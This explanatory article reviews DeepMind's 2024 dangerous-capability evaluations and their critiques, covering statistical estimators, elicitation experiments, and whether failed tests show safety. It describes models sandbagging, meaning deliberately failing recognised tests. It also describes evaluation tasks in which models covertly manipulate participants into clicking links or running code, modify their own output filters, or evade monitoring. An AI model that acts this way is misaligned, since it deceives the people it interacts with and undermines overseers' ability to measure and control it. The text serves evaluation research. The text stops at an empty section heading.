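# Reception and critiques of Mary Phuong's dangerous-capability evaluations

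## What the 2024 evaluations tested and how they estimated capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer systems or talking people into acting against their own interests. In March 2024, Google DeepMind published a suite of these tests, along with results for its Gemini 1.0 language models, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Outside researchers have since examined the paper's statistics and argued about how much its results prove.

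Mary Phuong, a research scientist at DeepMind, led the team and is the paper's first author. According to her profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, she now works on security and monitoring to keep models with unintended goals from causing severe harm when DeepMind uses them internally.

### What such tests are for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which had 21 authors including Phuong, made the case for these tests a year before the suite appeared. It started from the observation that developers do not fully control which abilities a model picks up in training. It argued that developers need to know both whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and whether it is inclined to. Dangerous-capability evaluations address only the first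 question.

Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues bad goals. A developer following this rule can act on a capability result without first determining the model's goals, which are much harder to test. The results would inform decisions about whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, how tightly to secure it, and what to tell outsiders.

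Shevlane and colleagues also asked testers to bring out a model's latent abilities. This is usually called elicitation, and it means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Under-elicitation, or doing too little of this, gives a score below what the model can do. Their example was GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance.

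How much elicitation is enough is partly a matter of judgement. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomy, published guidelines in the same month as DeepMind's paper. The guidelines separate failures that a little work would fix from failures that reflect a real limit. If a bug cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds, they advise the tester to fix the problem or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and honest efforts on practice tasks have not fixed this, the failure counts as a real limit. Fixable failures are treated differently because a thief who steals the model can retrain it, and a large public will try many more prompts than any test team. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

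### The four areas

DeepMind's suite covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were still in development. Phuong (2024) went through the four areas with examples in a July talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*. *Gemma 2* (2024), DeepMind's technical report on a later model, describes many of the tasks in more detail and lists Gemini 1.0 scores for comparison.

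In the persuasion tests, paid volunteers chatted with a model. In one task, "Hidden agenda", they were told that the chatbot would help them learn something new, but the model had secret instructions to get them to click a suspicious link, look up a researcher's email address or run obscured code. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of the models, got 18% of participants to click and 14% to run the code. The smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro got 43% to click but only 4% to run the code. *Gemma 2* attributes these rates in part to the setting, because people who sign up for studies on a research platform tend to trust what they are shown there.

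A task on factual questions also tested human persuaders, which makes the models' results easier to interpret. People arguing for a wrong answer shifted beliefs towards it by 23% on average, compared with 9% for Pro and 1% for Ultra. When arguing for the right answer, the models did about as well as people.

The cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The player was an agent, a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, browse and act over many steps. DeepMind wrote 13 of the challenges. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, part of a UK government collection of AI tests, reproduces them; in one, the agent has to find the administrator's password in an application's database. The agent had ten attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as solving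 it. For some challenges that involved guessing passwords, it also received a hint to use a short list of candidates. Ultra solved three of DeepMind's 13 challenges, 28 of 76 in an easier public set, and none of 13 harder ones based on the hacking-practice site Hack the Box.

Self-proliferation means that an AI system keeps itself running without human help by acquiring money and computing power and starting more copies of itself. No test covered the whole process. The companion page in Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* lists ten component tasks, including setting up an email account, installing a language model on a server, building a product and reimplementing a research paper. The easiest task was installing a Bitcoin wallet, which required the agent to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. Ultra completed none of the ten tasks from start to finish.

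The self-reasoning tests measured whether an agent could work out facts about its own situation and use them. The agent received an ordinary assignment that it could finish only by noticing and changing something in the software around it, such as a filter on its own outputs. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the Gemini 1.0 models, classifies these tests under "situational awareness" and reports that the models generally could not notice such opportunities without hints. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) mentions further evaluations that DeepMind has since built for situational awareness and for stealth, the ability to evade monitoring.

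In January 2024, the team tested models that Google had released in December 2023. Its main finding was that the models showed no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities, though it flagged "early warning signs". Judging by the scores, these signs might include a model getting one volunteer in seven to run unknown code and breaking into a few practice servers, which shows the beginnings of dangerous skills. *Gemini* similarly describes these evaluations as meant to serve as an early warning system that shows where safety work will be needed next.

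### Estimating a success rate that is close to zero

An agent that fails ten out of ten attempts might succeed one time in fifty or one time in a billion, and the difference matters when the task is dangerous. The paper therefore used a sequence of estimates, moving to the next when the previous one gave no answer. This account follows *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the first three estimates formally.

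The starting point is the end-to-end success rate, the fraction of attempts at the complete task that succeed. This estimate is unbiased but slow to obtain when success is rare. If the true rate is p, the tester needs on average 1/p attempts to see one success, and each attempt may take hours.

If no complete attempt succeeds, the milestone method takes over. The tester divides the task into n ordered steps and starts the agent at the beginning of each one, in a state prepared as though it had already finished everything before. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the separate success rates:

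P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone given that the first is done.

If an agent passes each of a task's two milestones one time in 20, its chance of completing the task is 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400. With 100 attempts at the whole task, the tester would have a 78% chance of seeing no successes, and about 95 of the runs would end at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. With 100 runs at each milestone instead, the tester can expect about five successes at each, and the variance of the estimate is nine to ten times lower. This takes roughly the same resources because each run covers only part of the task. The method assumes that the agent can finish the task only by passing every milestone in order. Where that is false, it tends to underestimate the agent's chance of success, as later experiments confirmed.

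A plain product of the milestone success rates falls to zero if the agent fails every run at one milestone, so the paper uses a further refinement. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. DeepMind ran the agent ten times per milestone and assumed beforehand that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After ten failures, the average estimate for that milestone is 1/12. The team reported a cautious upper estimate for the whole task. Under these assumptions, the true chance of success has a 97.5% probability of being below that figure.

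"Implement paper", a task with four milestones, is an extreme case of this. Pro and Ultra each failed all forty of their unguided runs. The average estimate for the task is (1/12)⁴, or about one in 20,700, and the upper figure that DeepMind reported was just under one in 2,700. The estimate is so small in large part because it multiplies four estimated success rates together, though the test had measured none of them above zero.

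When an agent failed all ten runs at a milestone, the team could also turn to a human helper. In expert best-of-N, the model produces N possible next actions at every step, and the tester ranks them by the probability the model gave to each. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one that looks like progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the model has received. Choosing option i costs

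log₂(i(i+1)) bits.

Each bit represents a halving of probability. The formula amounts to assuming that option i is the right one with probability 1/(i(i+1)), which is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an infinite list, these probabilities sum to 1. The first option therefore counts as 1 bit, the third as about 3.6 and the tenth as about 6.8. Bits add up over a task while the probabilities multiply, so an expert who chooses options 1, 1 and 3 has supplied about 5.6 bits, equivalent to a success chance of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 = 1/48. Even the model's first choice adds a bit, however obvious the step, and Højmark and colleagues identify this as a source of error.

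The last-resort method doesn't require the model to take any useful action. A person solves the task and writes down each action. The tester then computes, one word fragment at a time, the probability that the model would have produced exactly that text, given everything that came before. This gives a lower bound on the model's chance of solving the task, because there are usually many ways to solve it and the calculation counts only one.

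### Why a continuous measure

These last fallbacks, used for models that had failed the tests, were mainly useful for forecasting. Phuong said in the talk that very little work existed on the "time to trigger", meaning how long it will take for a successor to a failing model to pass the test. DeepMind wanted its tests to trigger some time before a capability became critical, which is when protective measures are due under its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024. A yes-or-no result gives no advance warning, but the team hoped that the number of bits of assistance would fall fairly smoothly from one model to the next, so that it could plot the trend and extend it. The team also commissioned forecasts from people with strong records of prediction to use alongside this trend.

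The self-proliferation scores in *Gemma 2* show what the measure adds:

| Model | Tasks completed | Milestones passed | Expert bits needed for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |

The three models score the same on complete tasks, but the other two columns both rank them in the same order. According to Phuong, Gemini 1.5 Pro came only two or three months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the help required fell by 15% over that time.

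The bits make more sense as a way to compare successive models than as literal probabilities. Taken literally, Ultra's total of about 1,300 bits per task means a one in 2¹³⁰⁰ chance of success, which is too small to plan around. Even for comparison, the forecast depends on the bits declining regularly from model to model, and there are too few models to establish that. DeepMind's later account of its safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), still recommends evaluations that capture gradual improvement rather than pass-or-fail tests, and gives the 2024 milestones as its example.

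Critics of the 2024 work were concerned that the tests understated what the models could do, that a model's failure on them is weak evidence that it is safe, that DeepMind disclosed too little about its testing, and that no firm rule connected the scores to decisions about training and release.

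## Experiments on whether the tests understated what models could do

DeepMind's estimates could be too low because the formulas behind them are biased, or because the team did not get the agents to perform at their best. Outside groups tested both possibilities in 2024. Højmark and colleagues tested the first by comparing the formulas' results with measured success rates. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, tested the second in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They tried to get a much higher score on a set of hacking exercises on which Gemini 1.0 had done poorly.

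### Comparing the estimates with measured success rates

Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o, or its older GPT-3.5, could solve at least sometimes, so that there would be measurable success rates to compare. They adapted four of them from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general AI assistants. In one, the agent works out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon, and in another it follows a trail of puzzles through folders. Each step depends on the result of the one before, which ought to suit the milestone method. The agent submitted an answer after every step so that software could grade it. The team ran each task 100 times from start to finish, and each milestone another 100 times.

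They first counted a run as a success only if every intermediate answer was right and came in the expected order. Under this grading the milestone estimates were good, and the measured rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for only one task. They then counted every run that ended with the right final answer, which is usually all that matters in practice. This time seven of the ten measured rates fell outside the interval, all above it. The table gives the results in per cent, with the upper end of each interval in brackets.

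| Task | Steps | Right final answer | Every step right, in order | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 (0.3) | 0.8 |
| Debug a program | 2 | 40 | 30 | 36 (45) | 5 |
| Marathon to the Moon | 2 | 25 | 20 | 18 (23) | under 0.1 |
| Collatz number sequence | 3 | 76 | 72 | 67 (75) | 14 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 48 | 38 | 32 (40) | 1.7 |
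| Scavenger hunt in folders | 5 | 79 | 46 | 39 (48) | 0.4 |
| Food sales spreadsheet | 2 | 95 | 73 | 77 (84) | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci number | 3 | 29 | 27 | 25 (33) | 1.7 |
| Volume of freon | 2 | 91 | 58 | 56 (65) | 0.2 |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 96 | 96 | 95 (97) | 0.4 |

The misses on the marathon and Collatz tasks are small enough that they could be due to chance, since a rate of 25% measured over 100 runs has a standard error of about four percentage points. On the scavenger hunt and freon tasks, though, the agent's success rate was far above the upper limit.

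The milestone method counts only successes that pass through its checkpoints, so it misses the other solutions that most tasks have. The milestones of DeepMind's "Build product" task have the agent sign up for a data service before it installs a piece of web software, though either order would work. An agent can also sometimes skip steps. One of the ten test tasks contained a step with twelve possible answers, so an agent that had got the earlier steps wrong could still guess right one time in twelve. In one maths problem, the team expected the model to work in kilometres per hour, but it worked in marathons per hour. Højmark and colleagues expect this bias to grow as tasks get more complex because, for example, a large codebase with several bugs offers many sensible places to start.

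The experiment may exaggerate the problem because agents sometimes solved a step but forgot to submit the answer or used the wrong syntax, and the software then marked the milestone as failed. A person reading the transcript would have caught some of these cases.

DeepMind started the agent on each milestone from a state that a person had prepared, while Højmark and colleagues mostly used a state that the agent had reached in an earlier successful run. This mattered a good deal for the hardest task, modifying a program twice. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first step, all with poor solutions, and starting the second step from those gave an estimate of 0.1%. When the team started the second step from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, which is higher than the measured rate under either way of grading. So a prepared starting point can also make the estimate too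 high, and this happened on the one task with a success rate near the range for which DeepMind designed the method.

The milestone method still has merits. The paper proves that splitting a task into necessary steps never makes the estimate noisier, if each step gets as many runs as the whole task would. The method also suits some of DeepMind's tasks well, such as the Bitcoin wallet, where it is hard to think of another route or another order for the steps.

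Expert best-of-N did much worse. Even the model's first option counts as one bit, which halves the estimate, so ten trivial steps give an estimate of one in 1,024 for a task that the agent would practically always complete. The doubling task is close to this case. The agent submits 1, then repeatedly doubles the number and submits the result, for eight steps. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert method's estimate was 0.4%, the result of eight halvings. The estimate for modifying a program twice was higher, at 0.8%, although the same model succeeded in only 3% of runs.

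Importance sampling is the standard statistical correction for cases like this. If a tester makes success more likely by choosing among outcomes, each outcome should get a weight equal to its probability without the help divided by its probability with the help. That weight is close to 1 for a step where nearly every option makes progress, but the formula in the 2024 paper never gives a value above 1/2.

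Højmark and colleagues show that recalibrating the formula would not solve this. An easy task may need few bits of help and a hard one many. Each trivial step added to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", requires one more bit but hardly changes the chance of success. With enough of these steps, the two tasks need the same number of bits but still have very different success rates, so no conversion from bits to probabilities can be right for both.

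The argument is a weaker objection to DeepMind's other use of the bits, which was to compare successive models on the same tasks. The surplus bit per step largely cancels out if the models take about the same number of steps. But a newer model that did more in each step would need fewer bits even if it were no better at finding the right action.

The team also tried a replacement method, in which the expert counts how many of ten sampled options make progress and treats that share as the step's success rate. This gave 98% for the doubling task and 36% for the Secret Santa puzzle, both close to the strictly graded rates, but only 24% for the freon task. The method treats every option the expert rejects as a dead end, which becomes less realistic as models get better at correcting their own mistakes. For future work, the team recommends methods that statisticians and engineers have developed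 for estimating rare events. The team thanks Phuong for clarifying the expert method.

It is uncertain how far the results apply to the 2024 evaluations. The experiments used OpenAI models and none of DeepMind's tasks, and the agents reached the right final answer at least a quarter of the time on nine of the ten tasks. But DeepMind needed the methods for success rates of perhaps one in thousands, which are very expensive to check. The test of expert best-of-N used only three runs per task. The team left failed runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates, but the estimates were still far too low.

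### Solving the same hacking exercises with better elicitation

The simplest results in the 2024 paper are the counts of tasks that the agents completed from start to finish. Under-elicitation affects these counts, but biased formulas do not. The Palisade experiment concerns one of the counts.

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag exercises from a practice site for high-school students. Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 that DeepMind used in the paper. (DeepMind's later *Gemma 2* report lists 28 of 76 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the company evidently changed the selection slightly.) Turtayev and colleagues removed 15 of the 100 exercises, mostly because they relied on web pages that were no longer available, and solved 81 of the remaining 85.

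Palisade describes its methods as simple and well known. The agent had more turns, a fuller record of what it had already done, and more software tools. It reasoned before each action, made a plan early on, and could attempt each exercise several times. It also used newer models than DeepMind's, with GPT-4o choosing the actions and OpenAI's o1-preview writing the plan. The jump from 30% to 95% is therefore partly due to better models, and Palisade's intermediate results help separate their effect from that of the methods.

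| Model and agent | Attempts per exercise | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, DeepMind's agent | not given by Palisade | 24 of 81 (30%) |
| GPT-4o, basic agent | 1 | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| GPT-4o, basic agent | 10 | 43 of 85 (51%) |
| GPT-4o for both actions and plan, improved agent | 5 | 79 of 85 (93%) |
| GPT-4o for actions, o1-preview for plan, improved agent | 5 | 81 of 85 (95%) |

Better elicitation made a larger difference than the change of model, whichever GPT-4o result is compared with Gemini 1.0's. With one attempt and a basic agent, GPT-4o did about as well as Gemini 1.0 had, so on that comparison the newer model contributed almost nothing. But DeepMind gave its agent ten attempts at each of the challenges it wrote itself, and if it did the same here, the right comparison is with GPT-4o's 43 of 85. The change of model then accounts for roughly 21 percentage points and better elicitation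 for another 42. An early version of the improved agent, using only GPT-4o and ten turns, reportedly completed 83% of the exercises, but the paper doesn't give the number of attempts, so 79 of 85 is the safer figure to use.

No single change explains the gain. When features of the final agent were changed one at a time, the score fell by three exercises without the planning step, by three without the extra software, and by four with ten turns instead of thirty. Returning to a looser format for the model's commands lowered the score by eight exercises, the largest loss from any change to the agent's design. With the smaller GPT-4o mini choosing the actions, the agent still solved 71 exercises.

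The final score probably overstates the agent's ability somewhat. In its elicitation guidelines, METR advises testers to improve an agent on one set of tasks and score it on another, so that they don't tailor it to the test. Palisade describes no separate set. Its researchers improved the agent by studying its logs from these exercises and installing software that the model had tried to use.

Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. The authors began to suspect this when a stuck agent submitted answers that belonged to other exercises. They then asked an agent to submit answers without solving anything, and it got nine exercises right. Seven of these took only a turn or two, which the authors attribute to the exercises being easy. In another case, the agent fetched data from a web address that belonged to a different exercise. They conclude that the training data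 probably included part of the benchmark, and that this may explain why GPT models started from a higher baseline than Gemini. They still consider the improvement from elicitation genuine, and the results support this, since counting all nine exercises as failures would leave at least 72 of 85 solved. The basic and improved agents also used the same GPT-4o, so both could draw on any memorised answers, though having more turns may make this easier.

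Palisade tested only OpenAI models, so its results do not show what Gemini 1.0 could have done. A weaker model might have gained less from the same help. The exercises are at high-school level, so a near-perfect score on them does not amount to a dangerous capability, and Palisade did not attempt the harder challenges in DeepMind's suite. But the experiment does undermine the use of 24 out of 81 as a measure of how good language models of that period were at hacking. Turtayev and colleagues point to a similar case from June 2024, when Google's security team Project Zero used better agent design to raise scores on a Meta hacking benchmark from 5% to 100% on one type of problem and from 24% to 76% on another.

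### How large a safety margin would have to be

Phuong had reported a similar effect at DeepMind in her July 2024 talk, before these studies appeared. She said the team had recently begun trying to push the scores up, as a kind of adversarial exercise, and that a few weeks of this had added about 30%. She did not specify which tests this covered, or whether she meant percentage points. She put the gain on most benchmarks between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 20%, so a few weeks of elicitation had raised scores more than two or three months of model development. She took this as a reason to build harder tests and set clear thresholds for action.

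According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, METR found that the elicitation method made a much larger difference than the model version on certain agent tasks.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, argues in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* that a test can still be useful despite under-elicitation if the developer allows for it. A thorough evaluation of a model that is nowhere near dangerous can waste money, and it may reveal little if every score is close to zero. The developer can instead use an easier test, which a model will pass before it passes the real one. Weak elicitation can also be enough if the developer acts at a score well below the dangerous level. The developer mainly needs to be running the full evaluation well by the time a model gets close to that level.

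For Gemini 1.0, this argument is a fairly good defence of the 2024 tests. Ultra completed none of the ten self-proliferation tasks, and Phuong acknowledged that even passing such tests would not yet justify drastic action, so the scores could have been considerably too low without an emergency going unnoticed.

The argument gets weaker as models improve, and Stein-Perlman himself qualifies it. He thinks developers more or less have to use basic techniques, such as further training, step-by-step reasoning and simple tools, because they can improve performance so much. Beyond these basics, the gap between decent and excellent elicitation "can be large and unpredictable". He also thought one of DeepMind's proposed margins should almost certainly be larger. DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests whenever effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better methods, had grown sixfold.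 The 2024 paper tentatively suggested a warning sign for self-proliferation that would appear when a model was likely within a sixfold increase of the critical level. That margin covers only the interval between two rounds of testing and leaves no room for under-elicitation.

Newer research supports his point about unpredictability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares scaffolds, the software that turns a language model into an agent, using the same models and questions. On the harder of two levels, Anthropic's Claude Opus answered 84% of questions correctly with its best scaffold and 56% with its worst. The effect was no smaller for more capable models, and on the harder level it grew with capability among Anthropic's models. The researchers expected that planning first would help on tasks that involve reading files, but they found almost no sign that it did, so testers evidently can't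 rely on choosing the best design in advance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which gave models larger budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer, describes its results as a conservative lower bound because it tried only one simple agent design.

METR's guidelines call for a moderate amount of elicitation, followed by a check on whether it was enough. The testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat their score. Palisade did something similar for DeepMind's hacking result, though with different models. In its *Autonomy evals guide*, METR estimates that a small, experienced team could hopefully carry out the procedure within a month.

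### DeepMind's later practice

Google DeepMind has since put much more effort into elicitation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes hacking tests in which agents had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. The Gemini 2.0 models had 10 to 30 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 and Gemini 3 Pro had 75. Gemini 3 Pro also had longer runs and extra tools, including web search. For each area of risk, staff sampled transcripts and looked for failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as errors in the test software, which is the kind of check METR had recommended in 2024.

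Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in DeepMind's existing set, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. It solved none of 13 new challenges that simulate a complete attack. The report warns that the extra attempts, steps and tools rule out a strict comparison between models, so the rise from six to 11 reflects both a better model and better elicitation, as Palisade's result did. DeepMind accepted this because it considered measuring the newest model accurately more important than consistency with older ones. That seems right for deciding whether a model is dangerous now, but it makes forecasting harder because a trend across models is difficult to interpret if the elicitation also changes.

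In the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind commits to seeking appropriate scaffolding and computing power for its tests, so that it can assess the systems people are likely to build with a model. It also acknowledges that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. The exception is AI research, where DeepMind does not expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does and can also look at how much its models speed up its own work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a dedicated section on elicitation.

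## Whether failing the tests shows that a model is safe

Even an accurate score doesn't settle whether a model that fails the tests is safe. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), DeepMind's technical report on a later family of models, says that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical capability levels. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, these are the levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risk without added protection. The report concludes that the model is "therefore unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". Under the April 2026 version of the framework, Google DeepMind accepts the risk of any model below all the listed levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to a serious incident.

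This reasoning generalizes from a few failed runs to the many attempts a released model will get, from practice tasks to real attacks, and from one model's results to its immediate successors.

### From a few runs to many attempts

DeepMind's upper estimate for the "Implement paper" task, just under one in 2,700, applies to a single complete trial. A model in use would get far more than one, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts the agent could make with its total chance of ever finishing the task still under 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They used the same test record of ten failures and no successes at each of four milestones.

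They first worked out how good the agent could be and still plausibly fail all forty runs. If it passes each milestone with probability p, the chance of forty failures in forty runs is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 8.8%. An agent that good would pass all four milestones in a row about once in 16,600 trials, so it could make 166 complete trials with just under a 1% chance of succeeding at least once.

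DeepMind's own upper figure would cover only about 27 trials, since 27/2,700 is 1%. The reanalysis does not compare the two calculations, which measure different things. DeepMind assumed before testing that all success rates were equally likely, then used the failures to estimate where the true rate probably lay. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues made no such assumption and ruled out only the rates at which so many failures would be surprising.

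The number of attempts covered also depends on what the agent loses when it fails:

| After a failure, the agent | Unit | Number covered |
|---|---|---|
| starts the task again | complete trials | 166 |
| starts the task again | attempts at one milestone | 169 by formula, 185 by computer-assisted proof |
| keeps the milestones it has passed | attempts at one milestone | 10 |

A complete trial runs from the start of the task until the agent fails or finishes, so it can include several attempts. However, most trials would end at the first milestone, and the average trial includes only about 1.1 attempts. The fair comparison is between 185 attempts and 10 attempts.

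The gap is so large because an agent that has to start again after every failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. At a success rate of 8.8%, an agent that keeps its progress has a 0.8% chance of finishing in ten attempts, 1.2% in eleven and about 98% in 100. An agent that has to start again has less than a 0.6% chance of finishing in 100 attempts.

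Keeping progress seems closer to how such tasks work in practice, because code an agent has written remains on the computer after a later step fails, and an email account stays open.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that the test did not check. The most important is that the agent's success rates in use never exceed those measured from the prepared starting points, whatever has happened earlier. An agent that learned from its failures could break this assumption. Another assumption is that the agent has no other route to the goal, but Højmark and colleagues found that agents often have one.

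Multiplying the success rates for separate milestones could also underestimate the chance of passing them all if many successes had a shared cause. Suppose one user in 20 finds a prompt that makes every step work, and everyone else fails at every step. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a success rate of 1/20. Multiplying these rates gives a 1/400 chance of passing both, but the actual chance for a randomly chosen user is 1/20.

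None of this suggests that Gemini 1.0 was close to succeeding, but ten failures per milestone are too few to distinguish an agent that succeeds 8% of the time from one that never does. More runs would help, but the number needed depends heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. For a four-milestone task, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many failures without a success testers would need to show that the risk over a million attempts is at most one in 10,000. They would need about 1,200 if the agent has to start again each time, and about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

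### From the tests to the threats

A model can also fail a test and still be dangerous if the test measures the wrong ability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this concern about two parts of the suite in a 2024 online discussion. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* lists his comments on DeepMind's tests and no one else's.

Greenblatt doubted that the persuasion tests measured what mattered. He thought much of the difficulty in real manipulation is deciding whom to influence and what to make them do, and the tests specified both in advance.

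He was more critical of the tests in which models judged whether code contained a security flaw, or whether a software change fixed one. He argued that the samples gave too little context to tell, although he was confident of this for only one dataset. He also suspected that models could recognise security fixes from the programmers' comments. Without human scores for comparison, he could not say whether 90% accuracy would mean hacking ability far above a person's or far below it. He would have left these tests out of the paper and perhaps moved the persuasion tests to an appendix, though he called the work useful overall.

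A member of the DeepMind team replied that persuasion matters in many threats, and that people who misuse a model can choose the target and the goal. Greenblatt said he had mainly been thinking of an AI acting on its own. He agreed that someone might use a model to swing votes, but thought a direct test of political persuasion would then be better. The DeepMind team member defended simple, general and cheap tests, and shared Greenblatt's doubts about how much anyone could conclude from the results, but considered them well worth reporting. They disagreed more about which threats to model and what to publish than about the strength of the evidence.

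A co-author, commenting personally in another discussion, gave an example of the problem. In the test where the model had to get someone to click a link, repeating the request worked surprisingly well, which may be why Gemini 1.0 Pro got 43% of participants to click and the more capable Ultra only 18%. The co-author also said that the team deliberately called its tests dangerous-capability evaluations rather than safety evaluations.

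In her July 2024 talk, Phuong also described the link between the tests and the threats as "very rough". She said the tests were not "at threshold", meaning they were not hard and realistic enough for a pass to justify strong protective action. The hacking exercises, for example, were toy problems designed mainly for entertainment and training.

Failing a test set below the danger threshold can still be good evidence of safety, as Stein-Perlman's defence of easier tests implies. But the threat must require the ability being tested, which is uncertain when the test is only roughly linked to the threat. The inference is fairly convincing for self-proliferation, since an AI that cannot set up accounts or install software would struggle to keep itself running. It is much less convincing for persuasion or for classifying code.

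Google DeepMind has since changed both kinds of test. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, it says it has retired its other cybersecurity evaluations in favour of a benchmark of key hacking skills. To interpret the scores, it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts to estimate the cost of each stage.

DeepMind's new manipulation study had 610 participants. Some talked to a chatbot, and others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. The researchers measured changes in belief and in behaviour, such as willingness to donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both outperformed the flashcards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. The flashcards provide the kind of baseline that Greenblatt had found missing from the code tests. But DeepMind still tells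 the model which position to argue for, so the study does not address his point about choosing whom to influence and why.

### From one model to the next

Test results also go out of date. In the same talk, Phuong described a "really steep" rise in scores from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro, of about 20% on most benchmarks and 10% on some persuasion measures. DeepMind's forecasters, consulted in late 2023, expected leading models to reach some of the critical capability levels in 2025 or 2027.

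By DeepMind's assessment, Gemini had reached none of the critical levels by November 2025, although it came closer to two of them. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, a lower level that warns that a model may reach the critical one before the next assessment. The company at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but later analysis concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro also met the cyber alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro did too, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document.

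The 2025 forecasts therefore look somewhat early, but they are hard to score because DeepMind has changed the definitions. In September 2025 it moved from judging capability largely in isolation towards estimating the additional harm that a model would cause in the real world. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro fell below the weapons alert threshold that Deep Think had reached under the old one, although it did better than Deep Think on one of the biology benchmarks. DeepMind considers the new threshold better calibrated to real harm, but a model can still fall below it partly because the threshold has changed.

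Alert thresholds also rely on what *Gemini 2.5* calls an approximate continuity assumption. They give enough warning only if abilities grow fairly gradually between rounds of testing. Persuasion shows how much abilities can change over a few model generations. In the 2024 tests, Gemini 1.0 Ultra was far worse than people at arguing for false answers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*, researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute have since found that language models outperform the best human experts in persuasion contests on controversial issues. The two studies used different tests, but Ultra's failure clearly did not indicate what later models could do.

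A failed test may also be harder to interpret when the model is more capable, because the model could recognise the test and fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Center for AI Safety lists awareness of being tested among the behaviours that researchers hope to detect by studying models' hidden reasoning. DeepMind's tests of situational awareness offer some indirect evidence, since a model that is poor at working out its own situation is less likely to notice a test. But a model hiding its abilities would also score low, so these tests alone cannot rule out sandbagging.

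Reading a model's written reasoning is a partial check on whether it failed deliberately. Google DeepMind found that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about its answers. Testers therefore have a reasonable chance of spotting a deliberate failure, provided the model writes down its plan.

### The 2025 safety case

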